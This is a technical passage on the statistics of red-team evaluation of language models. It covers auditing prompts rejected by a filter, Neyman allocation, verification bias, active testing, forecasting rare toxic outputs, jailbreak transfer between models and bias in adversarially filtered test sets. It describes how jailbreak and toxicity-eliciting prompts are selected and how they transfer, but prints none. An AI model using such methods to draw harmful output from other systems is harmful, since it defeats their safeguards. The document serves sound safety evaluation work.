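A tester who suspects where the missed failures are can divide the rejected prompts into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. Each group's weight is its size divided by the number of prompts audited in it.

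The tester can group the rejected prompts by topic or form. Suppose all 85 missed covert failures are among 10,000 rejected prompts that ask for stories. If the tester uses half of the 2,000 queries on stories, they will find 8 or 9 covert failures on average and will almost certainly find at least one. The remaining 1,000 queries have to cover 84,450 other prompts, so the estimate for those becomes less precise. The tester also has to identify stories as a likely source of missed failures before seeing any results.

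Grouping by the filter's score needs no such guess. A standard rule for dividing the queries is Neyman allocation. If group $h$ contains $N_h$ prompts and a share $p_h$ of them would fail, the number of prompts to audit in it is

$$n_h \propto N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}.$$

This gives more queries to large groups and to groups with mixed results. In this invented split of the 94,450 rejects, most of the missed failures scored just below the cut-off:

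| Group | Rejected prompts | Missed failures | Queries in proportion to size | Queries by Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the cut-off | 14,450 | 300 | 306 | 843 |
| Lower scores | 80,000 | 100 | 1,694 | 1,157 |

A simple random audit of 2,000 prompts estimates the number of missed failures with a standard error (a typical error) of about 136. Auditing each group in proportion to its size only lowers this to 135. Neyman's rule lowers it to 107, and a simple random audit would need about 3,150 prompts to match that.

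The tester has to estimate $p_h$ from the filter's scores or from a small pilot audit. Relying on the scores is risky because the audit is meant to find where they are wrong. It therefore makes sense to keep a substantial share of the queries for the low-scoring group, even if the filter predicts almost no failures there.

### Retraining the filter on the results

An audit can label prompts that the filter wrongly scored low, which the main test can't do because it leaves them out. In the earlier pool of 8,000 prompts on four topics, the tester never sent any stories, so the filter kept underestimating how often they fail. A random audit of 72 of the 7,200 leftover prompts would include about ten stories, about five of which would fail. Retraining the filter on these results would raise its estimate for stories, so the next round of testing would include some.

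For the training data to represent the whole pool, each prompt needs the same weight as in the estimate. In the audited example, one rejected prompt would count as much as 47 prompts that passed. The eight audit failures would then count as 378 failures, and a small model might memorise their wording. The tester can limit the weights, which biases the data somewhat towards the prompts that passed, or search the rejects for prompts similar to the eight failures and send those too. Failures found this way are useful for training, but they don't belong in the audit estimate because the tester didn't draw them at random.

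The tester can't use the same audit to measure the retrained filter, because the filter was trained on the audit's results. The tester must run a new audit unless some of the results were set aside before training. With the set-aside results and their weights, the tester can also compare several candidate filters without new queries.

### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers met the same problem when they evaluated quick diagnostic tests. They measure a quick test's accuracy by comparing it with a slower or more invasive test that settles the diagnosis. But doctors tend to order the second test for patients who already look ill. If researchers then study only patients who had both tests, they can badly misjudge the quick test's accuracy, an error called verification bias.

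A filter is like the quick test, and querying the target is like the slower one. After the audit in the example, the tester knows the outcome for 7,550 prompts, including 608 failures. The filter passed 600 of those failures, so without the weights, the tester would report a recall of 98.7% instead of 61%. Leaving out the weights would also make the filter look worse on harmless prompts, because it passed 71% of those with known outcomes but only about 5% of those in the whole pool.

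Begg and Greenes published an early correction in 1983. As *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains, it uses the pattern of disease among verified patients with positive results and among verified patients with negative results. Researchers then apply these two disease rates to everyone with the same result, whether verified or not. With $s$ as the share of prompts that pass the filter, $h$ as the hit rate and $e$ as the failure rate among audited rejects, the same calculation gives

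$$\text{recall} = \frac{hs}{hs + e(1-s)}.$$

In the example, $s$ is 5.55%, $h$ is 10.8% and $e$ is 0.4%, so recall is 61%, as before.

The correction assumes that only the quick test's result determined who got the second test. If doctors also used other information about the patient, the two disease rates are biased. In an audit, a tester who picks rejected prompts because they look suspicious breaks this assumption. If 40 of 2,000 such prompts failed, scaling that rate up to all the rejected prompts would give an estimate of 1,889 missed failures and a recall of 24%, even if the filter had missed only 400.

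### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers in large American lawsuits have to hand over relevant documents from collections that can run to millions of files. They search with keywords or a trained classifier, and the other side wants to know what the search missed. The documents the search does not select are called the null set, and the share of them that are relevant is called the elusion. An elusion test estimates that share from a random sample of the null set, just as an audit sample does for rejected prompts.

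In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered whether a drug company should run such a test after a keyword search. The company objected to the expense but gave no evidence of it. The court found the test reasonable and the sample small for a case of that size. Under the plaintiffs' proposed protocol, the company would also hand over any relevant documents in the sample, and the two sides would discuss changes to the search terms. Similarly, a tester can report audit failures and use them to improve the filter.

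The protocol set a confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which requires a sample of about 2,400. That margin is too coarse for rare failures. In the invented pool, 2% of the rejects is 1,889 prompts, more than three times the number of failures found. The 2-point margin is the worst case, for a share near 50%. The interval is much narrower when elusion is close to zero, but it can still be wide relative to the estimate. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* (2023, FindLaw), a sample of 2,397 from a null set of 590,706 documents contained two relevant ones. Scaled up to the whole null set, that is about 490 missed documents, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,800.

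A filter with low elusion can also have poor recall. The Rockford order quotes a 2012 article that treated elusion below 5% as a reasonable result. In the invented pool, with 600 failures found, 5% elusion would mean about 4,700 missed failures and 11% recall. The tester should therefore convert elusion into recall before judging the filter.

Measuring recall directly, from a random sample of the whole collection, takes even more work. According to e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 400 relevant documents. If 1% of the collection is relevant, someone would have to read about 40,000 documents to find them. The dialogue recommends estimating recall from elusion instead. This helps because the documents that the search found are already counted, but estimating recall to within 5 points in the invented pool would still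 take an audit of about 17,000 rejects.

#### Checking the judge as well

*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a post from ACEDS, a trade association for legal document specialists, warns that sampling only the null set can overestimate recall. It recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant or irrelevant, because reviewers make mistakes too.

People can estimate how many toxic responses the judge missed by reading a sample of the responses to prompts that passed the filter. Suppose they read 200 of the 4,950 responses that the judge called harmless and find four toxic ones. This suggests that the judge missed about 99 toxic responses in total. The filter missed another 378, so the whole pipeline found about 56% of the toxic responses, or less if the judge also missed some in the audit.

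False alarms in the audit distort the result more than false alarms in the main test. If the judge wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless responses, about ten of the 600 failures in the main test and about four of the eight in the audit are false, and each of those four audit failures has a weight of 47. Without the false alarms, estimated recall would be 76% instead of 61%. People should therefore read every flagged response in the audit, which takes a few minutes when there are eight, and check a sample of the flagged responses in the main test by the same standard.

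### Active testing

A plain audit uses most of its queries on prompts that almost certainly won't produce toxic responses. Active testing tries to choose more informative examples, then corrects the estimate for that selection. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues developed the method in *Active Testing* (2021) for machine-learning models whose test data are expensive to label.

In the terms used here, the tester sends $M$ of $N$ prompts one at a time. Let $u_m$ be the chance of choosing the $m$-th prompt, divided by what that chance would be in a random draw from the prompts that remain. Let $y_m$ be 1 if the prompt fails and 0 otherwise. The estimated base rate is

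$$\hat{b} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m y_m, \qquad v_m = \frac{N-M}{(N-m)\,u_m} + \frac{M-m}{N-m}.$$

If the tester chooses prompts uniformly at random, every weight $v_m$ is 1. When the sample is a small part of the pool, a prompt with ten times the usual chance of selection has a weight of about 0.1, and a prompt with a tenth of the usual chance has a weight of about 10. The estimate is right on average for any nonzero probabilities, but well-chosen probabilities make it more precise.

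Ideally, a tester would choose each example with probability proportional to its true loss, which here means choosing only failures. In a pool of 100,000 prompts with 1,000 failures, each failure would then have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a weight of 0.01, so a single query would give the exact base rate of 1%. This would require already knowing every failure, so Kossen and colleagues use a surrogate model to predict the loss. They also give every example a minimum probability, so that a wrong prediction can't produce enormous weights.

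With image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one. Leaving out the weights made the models look worse than they were. The choice of surrogate mattered a great deal. For one classifier trained on little data, choosing examples by the classifier's own uncertainty was worse than choosing them at random. A simpler kind of model worked best as the surrogate, probably because its mistakes differed from the classifier's.

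#### Large language models

The original method retrains the surrogate as labels arrive and runs the target on the whole pool before choosing what to label. This is fine when people write the labels and running the target takes little compute, but doing so for every prompt defeats the purpose of a filter. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) removed both steps. Their surrogate is a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and it stays fixed during the test. In one version, the surrogate's uncertainty determines each input's probability of being selected, so the target answers only the selected inputs.

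They tested Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, including hate speech recognition. The squared error of the estimates was typically 25% to 50% lower than with random sampling (median 32%). Random sampling would need about 47% more examples to match the median reduction. The 7-billion-parameter model was a good enough surrogate for the 70-billion one. The version that ran the target only on selected inputs also did well, but they tried it with only one pair of models.

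Active testing with the larger surrogate did badly on a set of film reviews because many labels were wrong. Of the 45 examples on which the target appeared to make its worst mistakes, 75% were mislabelled. When the researchers removed examples like these, the problem disappeared. Relying on an automatic judge carries the same risk, because a method that selects surprising results will also tend to select the judge's errors.

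Testers normally run active testing only once, so they also need a way to measure the uncertainty of its estimate. Berrada and colleagues resample the weighted results many times and see how much the estimate varies. Their intervals, meant to contain the true size of the error 95% of the time, did so 88% of the time overall and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels.

#### Open-ended responses

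The tasks in that study have a fixed set of answers, whereas a toxicity test involves free text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that two adaptations of the weighted estimator failed to beat random sampling when models wrote out their answers. They attribute this to the weights. If the surrogate is confident on a question where the target does poorly, that question is unlikely to be selected but gets a large weight if it is, so a few such questions can dominate the estimate.

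Their alternative goes back to groups. A smaller model answers every question ten times, and a program measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It puts the questions with no disagreement in one group and divides the rest into four more by level of disagreement. The tester then samples each group at random, using an approximation of Neyman's rule:

$$n_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right).$$

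Here $p_h$ is how consistently the smaller model answers the questions in the group. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the constant of 0.75 keeps each group's sampling rate to at most 1.67 times that of any other, which limits the damage a poor surrogate can do.

With 70 labels, the method reduced the squared error by up to 28%, and on average it needed 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. These results come from questions with known answers, where mistakes are far more common than toxic responses usually are. For rare failures, the constant is probably too large. With this constant and the failure rates in the earlier table, the tester would sample prompts just below the cut-off at only 1.14 times the rate of the others, compared with four times under Neyman's rule, and would lose nearly all the benefit of that rule.

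### Finding more failures without a better estimate

The trade-off described earlier between finding failures and estimating how common they are also appeared in *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, November 2026), a study of AI agents that compared ways to select tasks from ten benchmarks without running the agent first. In the method that was best at finding failures, Claude Sonnet 5 rated each task's difficulty on several factors, such as how hard the reasoning would be, and the tester ran the tasks with the highest total scores.

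SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software-repair tasks. These are the median results for 13 agents when each method could select 100 tasks:

| Method | Failures found | Error in estimated success rate | Cost of running the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.4 | 3.3 percentage points | $45 |
| One task at a time from each category | 29.0 | 1.8 | $47 |
| Highest difficulty on several factors | 53.0 | 25.8 | $80 |

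Selecting difficult tasks found nearly twice as many failures as random choice but made the agents look much worse than they were. It also cost more, because difficult tasks take longer to run. Cycling through categories of task gave the most accurate estimate but found barely more failures than random choice. Across all ten benchmarks, random choice estimated success rates significantly better than any of the difficulty-based methods.

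Producing the difficulty ratings for all ten benchmarks cost about $45.50. GPT-4o mini did it for 93 cents with broadly similar results, so this kind of filter doesn't need a strong model.

If a tester runs only the 100 tasks rated most difficult out of 500, weighting can't correct the estimated success rate, because the other 400 had no chance of selection. Adding a small random sample of those 400 can correct it. GPT 5.2 Codex failed 136 of the 500 tasks, including 53 of the 100 most difficult, so the other 400 contained 83 failures. If the tester also ran 40 of those 400 at random, each failure among them would count as 10. The estimated success rate would then have a calculated error of about 4 percentage points on average. The tester would run 140 tasks in all, still find the 53 failures among the most difficult tasks, and get an estimate nearly as accurate as one from 100 random tasks.

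### Forecasting failures that the audit did not find

The $3/n$ bound does not account for how close the audited prompts came to failing. A forecast can, if the tester knows the probability that each prompt draws a toxic response. For example, if two audits both find no failures, but the highest probability is one in a million in the first and 20% in the second, the second filter has probably missed more failures.

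*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that estimates the probability of an unwanted output for each test query, then extrapolates from the highest probabilities to estimate how many other queries would exceed a chosen threshold. The method made good forecasts even when no test query had exceeded the threshold.

The researchers' preferred curve for extrapolation, based on a statistical theory of extreme values, did much better than a log-normal one, which assumes that the logarithms follow a bell curve. The log-normal curve only moderately underestimated the most extreme probabilities, but this made it underestimate the number of dangerous queries by a huge margin. Much of the evidence concerns the probability of particular keywords, because the probability of any complete response is tiny. It may be harder to forecast whether a judge would call a whole response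 toxic.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses the same branch of statistics to forecast the worst query a deployed model will receive. If one query in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, an audit of 2,000 prompts has an 18% chance of including such a query. A million user queries would include about 100.

These forecasts assume that the test queries are a random sample from the same source as future queries. For a filtered test, the tester has to forecast from audited rejects, because the prompts that passed the filter come from a different part of the pool. The method also assumes that the probabilities continue smoothly beyond the highest one observed. If covert failures have a separate cause and none of the audited prompts comes close to triggering it, the curve contains no information about them.

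The tester also needs a probability for each prompt, while an ordinary audit needs only a yes or no. This may take little extra work if the tester has access to the target's token probabilities. Otherwise, the tester has to sample many responses per prompt. At 100 responses each, auditing 2,000 rejects would take 200,000 queries, twice as many as sending every prompt in the pool once.

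## Reusing a filter or a filtered test set on other models

A filter trained on a target's responses reflects that target as it was when the tester collected the labels. To avoid paying for another 4,000 labels, a tester might reuse the filter on the model's next version or on a competitor's model, or keep the prompts that passed the filter as a fixed test set. Either can give misleading results if the new model fails on different prompts.

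### After the developer retrains the target

A filter goes out of date fastest when the developer repairs the target model using the failures that the filter found. The model then handles the filter's highest-scoring prompts best, while the failures that the filter missed may remain. The prompt writer in *Active Attacks* moved on to other weaknesses after each repair, but a fixed filter keeps selecting the prompts that the repair addressed.

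The first sign is a falling hit rate. In the invented pool of 100,000 prompts, the filter passed 5,550 prompts, of which 600 failed. Suppose only 60 of them fail after retraining, so the hit rate drops from 10.8% to 1.1%. Very different changes in the model could explain this:

| Effect of retraining | Failures found | Failures missed | Expected failures in an audit of 2,000 rejects | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
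| None (the original model) | 600 | 400 | 8 | 60% |
| Fewer failures everywhere | 60 | 40 | 1 | 60% |
| Fewer failures only among prompts that pass | 60 | 400 | 8 | 13% |
| Fewer failures among prompts that pass, more among the rest | 60 | 940 | 20 | 6% |

The hit rate is 1.1% whether failures became rarer everywhere or new failures replaced the old ones. In the first case, the model is ten times safer and the filter still works as well as before, but in the second, the model is no safer and the filter misses nearly all of its failures. The tester needs an audit sample to find out which has happened.

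A rising failure rate in the audit is the clearest sign of a stale filter. If the true rate among rejects had not changed, a rise from 8 failures to 20 or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. But recall can also fall sharply while the audit rate stays the same, as the table shows, so the tester should recalculate recall after every update. Each recalculation needs a new random sample, because the developer may have repaired the failures in the old one. The judge and the target's settings also have to stay the same, because changing either could change the results.

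Old failures are still useful for checking that a fix still works. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) reports that Amazon's team kept adding to its internal test sets as red teaming found new problems, partly to avoid overfitting to a fixed set. The team also checked that the models had not regressed on risks identified earlier.

### Using the filter on a different model

A filter built for one model mainly finds the failures that another model shares with it. Suppose models A and B each fail on 1,000 prompts in the invented pool, and they share 500 of these failures. The filter, trained on A, passes 60% of A's failures and 5% of everything else. It therefore passes 300 of the shared failures but only about 25 of the 500 prompts that only B fails on. Its recall is 60% for A and 33% for B, and the hit rates are 10.8% for A and 5.9% for B. A therefore looks nearly twice as unsafe as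 B, although their base rates are equal.

Recall could be even lower if the prompts for B also come from a new source, since DistillSeq's filters matched the labels less closely on unfamiliar data.

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) gives an early measurement of how often prompts that draw toxic text from one model also draw it from another. The researchers took 100 very short prompts that had all drawn toxic comments from GPT-2 and sent them to a version of GPT-3. They read the outputs and judged 21% of them toxic. The prompts were useful for finding failures in GPT-3, but the difference between 21% and 100% doesn't show that GPT-3 was safer, because the researchers had chosen only prompts that worked on GPT-2.

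Later work also finds that transfer is uneven. When Shelar and Desell tested prompts evolved on one model against six others, average toxicity scores fell sharply, but some prompts still worked fairly well, and the highest score on each model was between 0.40 and 0.54. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that attacks transferred more often if they worked reliably on the first model and if the two models represented ordinary prompts in similar ways. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attacks from an early training run did not always transfer well to other defending models.

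### Why a filtered test set compares models unfairly

The bias is largest when the tester selects prompts by one model's actual failures. Suppose models A and B each fail on 500 of 10,000 prompts, their failures are independent, and each model always responds to a given prompt in the same way. Both models then fail on only 25 of the same prompts. If the tester keeps just the 500 prompts on which A fails, A's failure rate on the new test set is 100% and B's is 5%. Selecting by B's failures instead would reverse these rates.

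Shared failures narrow the gap. If both models have a base rate of $b$ and their failures have a correlation of $\phi$, B's failure rate on A's failures is

$$b + \phi(1-b).$$

*The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models' results on 500 calculation problems. With a base rate of 5%, these correlations would give B a failure rate of 41% to 67%, well below A's 100%. Toxic responses may overlap more or less between models than calculation errors do.

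The overlap also depends on which models the tester compares. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Models that share A's developer or base architecture may therefore fail more often on a test set selected with A than unrelated models do.

#### Random variation between responses

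If responses vary, some prompts enter the test set only because A happened to fail on the one attempt that counted. Let $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ be the two models' chances of failing on a given prompt, and let $E$ mean the average over the pool. When one response from A decides whether a prompt stays, the expected failure rates on new responses are

$$\text{A: } \frac{E[\rho_A^2]}{E[\rho_A]}, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{E[\rho_A\rho_B]}{E[\rho_A]}.$$

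These examples all give each model a base rate of 5%. A "weak spot" is a prompt on which a model can fail:

| Pattern of failures | A, counting the responses used for selection | A, new responses | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent weak spots, failing every time | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Half of the weak spots shared, failing every time | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Independent weak spots, failing half the time | 100% | 50% | 5% |
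| Identical weak spots, failing half the time | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Every prompt equally likely to cause a failure | 100% | 5% | 5% |

Testing A again with new responses removes the part of the gap that comes from luck. This makes the comparison fair if the two models have the same weak spots or none. If A has weak spots that B doesn't share, the comparison is still unfair, because A will keep failing more often than B on the prompts that hit them.

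### Studies of adversarially filtered test sets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this bias directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. To build harder tests of language understanding, they filtered four datasets with each of 18 models in turn. They trained many simple classifiers on the model's internal representations, removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process on the remaining questions.

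The filtered sets were harder for nearly every model. On one dataset, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The models' ranking also depended on which one did the filtering. Part of this was noise. Scores on the hardest sets were within about ten percentage points of one another, so a few answers could change a model's rank.

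When Phang and colleagues tested a model on questions filtered with the same pretrained model, its rank typically fell by several places and never improved, which noise doesn't explain. They had fine-tuned the tested copy separately from the filtering copy, so the bias survived further training. A new version of a chatbot could be at a similar disadvantage on a test set that its predecessor helped to select.

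Filtering also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. A toxicity test set filtered the same way would contain too many borderline responses and judge errors, which would make small differences between models hard to trust.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. It contains 437 questions filtered against GPT-3 and 380 unfiltered ones, and reports results for each part separately. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that two GPT-3 models did significantly better on the unfiltered part. This alone doesn't prove a bias against GPT-3, because the filtered questions may be harder for all models. A larger drop from the unfiltered to the filtered part for GPT-3 than for unrelated models would be evidence of bias.

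### Toxicity sets built by filtering

The most widely reused example is the "challenging" subset of about 1,200 prompts that drew toxic text from all five models Gehman and colleagues tested. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) lists these models as GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two versions of CTRL. Researchers still use the subset on much newer models, for example in *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) and *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*.

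None of today's models were used to select these prompts, so the most direct form of the bias is absent. But the subset reflects the weaknesses of models without refusal training, so a current model could do well on it and still give toxic responses to other prompts.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) uses both the challenging prompts and 1,200 drawn at random from the non-toxic ones, to cover ordinary use as well as the worst case. The two samples can't be combined into a failure rate for the whole dataset, because more than 20,000 toxic prompts outside the challenging subset had no chance of being selected.

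#### How one set chose its prompts

Luong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, started with more than a million real conversations between users and 25 language models. They kept the first prompt of a conversation if HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier, scored the model's logged response above 0.5. This left 6,571 prompts.

Next, five open models answered those prompts, and Perspective API scored the answers on six measures, such as insults and threats. The researchers ranked the prompts separately for each model, averaged the ranks, and took the top 1,000 on each measure. After removing duplicates, they had 2,546 prompts. They then compared the same five models with others that had played no part in the selection. These are the general toxicity scores, where higher means more toxic:

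| Model | Helped select the prompts | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | No | 17.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | No | 18.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 23.0 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | No | 24.4 |
| Gemini Pro | No | 27.6 |
| Orca 2 7B | Yes | 41.8 |
| Orca 2 13B | No | 43.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | No | 44.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | Yes | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | 54.4 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | Yes | 58.5 |

The three highest scores belong to models that helped select the prompts. These models may be more toxic, but the selection would tend to raise their scores even if they weren't. This makes the gap between Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral hard to interpret. The finding that Llama 2 7B did better than ChatGPT and Gemini is more convincing, because the selection probably put it at a disadvantage.

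Averaging ranks over five models limits the influence of any one model. ChatGPT was not one of the five, but the set still drew much more toxic text from it than a comparison set with similarly toxic prompts did (24.4 against 5.3). ChatGPT must therefore share many of the five models' weaknesses, although the two sets also differ in the form of their prompts.

The mix of prompts can still reverse a ranking. On 97 prompts that used the same jailbreak template, ChatGPT scored 58.3 and Orca 2 7B scored 25.8, though Orca 2 7B scored higher on the full set. A filter that favoured this template would make ChatGPT look more toxic than Orca 2 7B.

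### Selecting with several models

Using several models to select prompts reduces the bias against any one of them. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, tried this with attacks on 200 harmful behaviours. They generated a pool of prompts, tested it on four small open models, and selected 500 prompts by different rules. The following averages are for ten other models:

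| Selection rule | Attack success rate | Pairs of models clearly separated | Behaviours covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Prompts that worked on the most models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each behaviour in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |

Choosing the prompts that worked on the most models gave the highest success rate, but the resulting set was worse at telling models apart. If nearly every prompt works on nearly every model, the models' success rates differ little. Choosing the best prompts for each behaviour kept most of the gain in success rate and separated the models almost as well as random selection did.

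Zhang and colleagues then checked for family bias by removing the Llama or Gemma models from the selection. The success rates for four related models fell by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and their ranks barely changed. This is encouraging, though three of the four had success rates of at least 90%, so bias had little room to raise them. The fourth model's rate fell by a fifth, from 7.0% to 5.6%, but on 500 prompts that is only seven fewer successes.

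Another option is to keep every prompt on which at least one of the compared models fails. In the example with A and B, this gives 975 prompts, and each model fails on 51% of them. The comparison between A and B is fair, but a third model with the same base rate and independent failures would fail on only 5% of these prompts. Whoever adds a new model has to run it on the original pool and add its failures to the test set too. It is simpler to select prompts using models that won't appear in the comparison, preferably from several developers.

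### Keeping an unfiltered set

A random sample of prompts from the original pool gives every model the same test, whatever the filter was trained on. On 1,000 random prompts, A and B would each fail about 50 times, which would correct the impression from the filtered set that A is twenty times as unsafe as B. Evaluators can then compare the models on the random set and use the filtered set for examples of failures.

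The drawback is that this takes many queries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, a tester needs about 1,500 random prompts for each model. For rates of 0.5% and 0.3%, the number rises to about 15,600. With a smaller random set, the tester may have to report that the difference is unclear.

### What to publish with a filtered set

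Anyone who publishes a filtered set should include enough detail for others to judge the selection and repeat it:

| Detail | Use to the reader |
|---|---|
| Selection rule and cut-off | Applying the same filter to new prompts |
| Source and size of the pool, and number of prompts that passed | Seeing how extreme the selection was |
| Models used to select, with versions and settings | Knowing whose scores the selection may have raised |
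| Judge and number of responses per prompt | Checking what counted as a failure |
| Random set and its results | Comparing models without the filter |

Luong and colleagues report most of this, including the number of prompts left after each stage. Saving the selecting model's responses is also worthwhile, because the model may become unavailable. *Benchmark Inflation* describes an attempt to build a new set of questions equivalent to TruthfulQA's. The researchers had to leave out the filtered part because the version of GPT-3 used for filtering was no longer available.

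Different numbers of attempts per prompt would also create false differences between scores on a filtered set. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison with this problem, in which one attack method succeeded 89% of the time and another 31%. The first method had up to 392 responses per prompt in which to find a success, while the second had one.

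The judge can also make equally safe models appear different. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but its labels give failure rates of 60% and 46% because it misses more failures in one model and wrongly flags more responses from the other. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each model, and warn that such problems are often impossible to correct later without very detailed logs.
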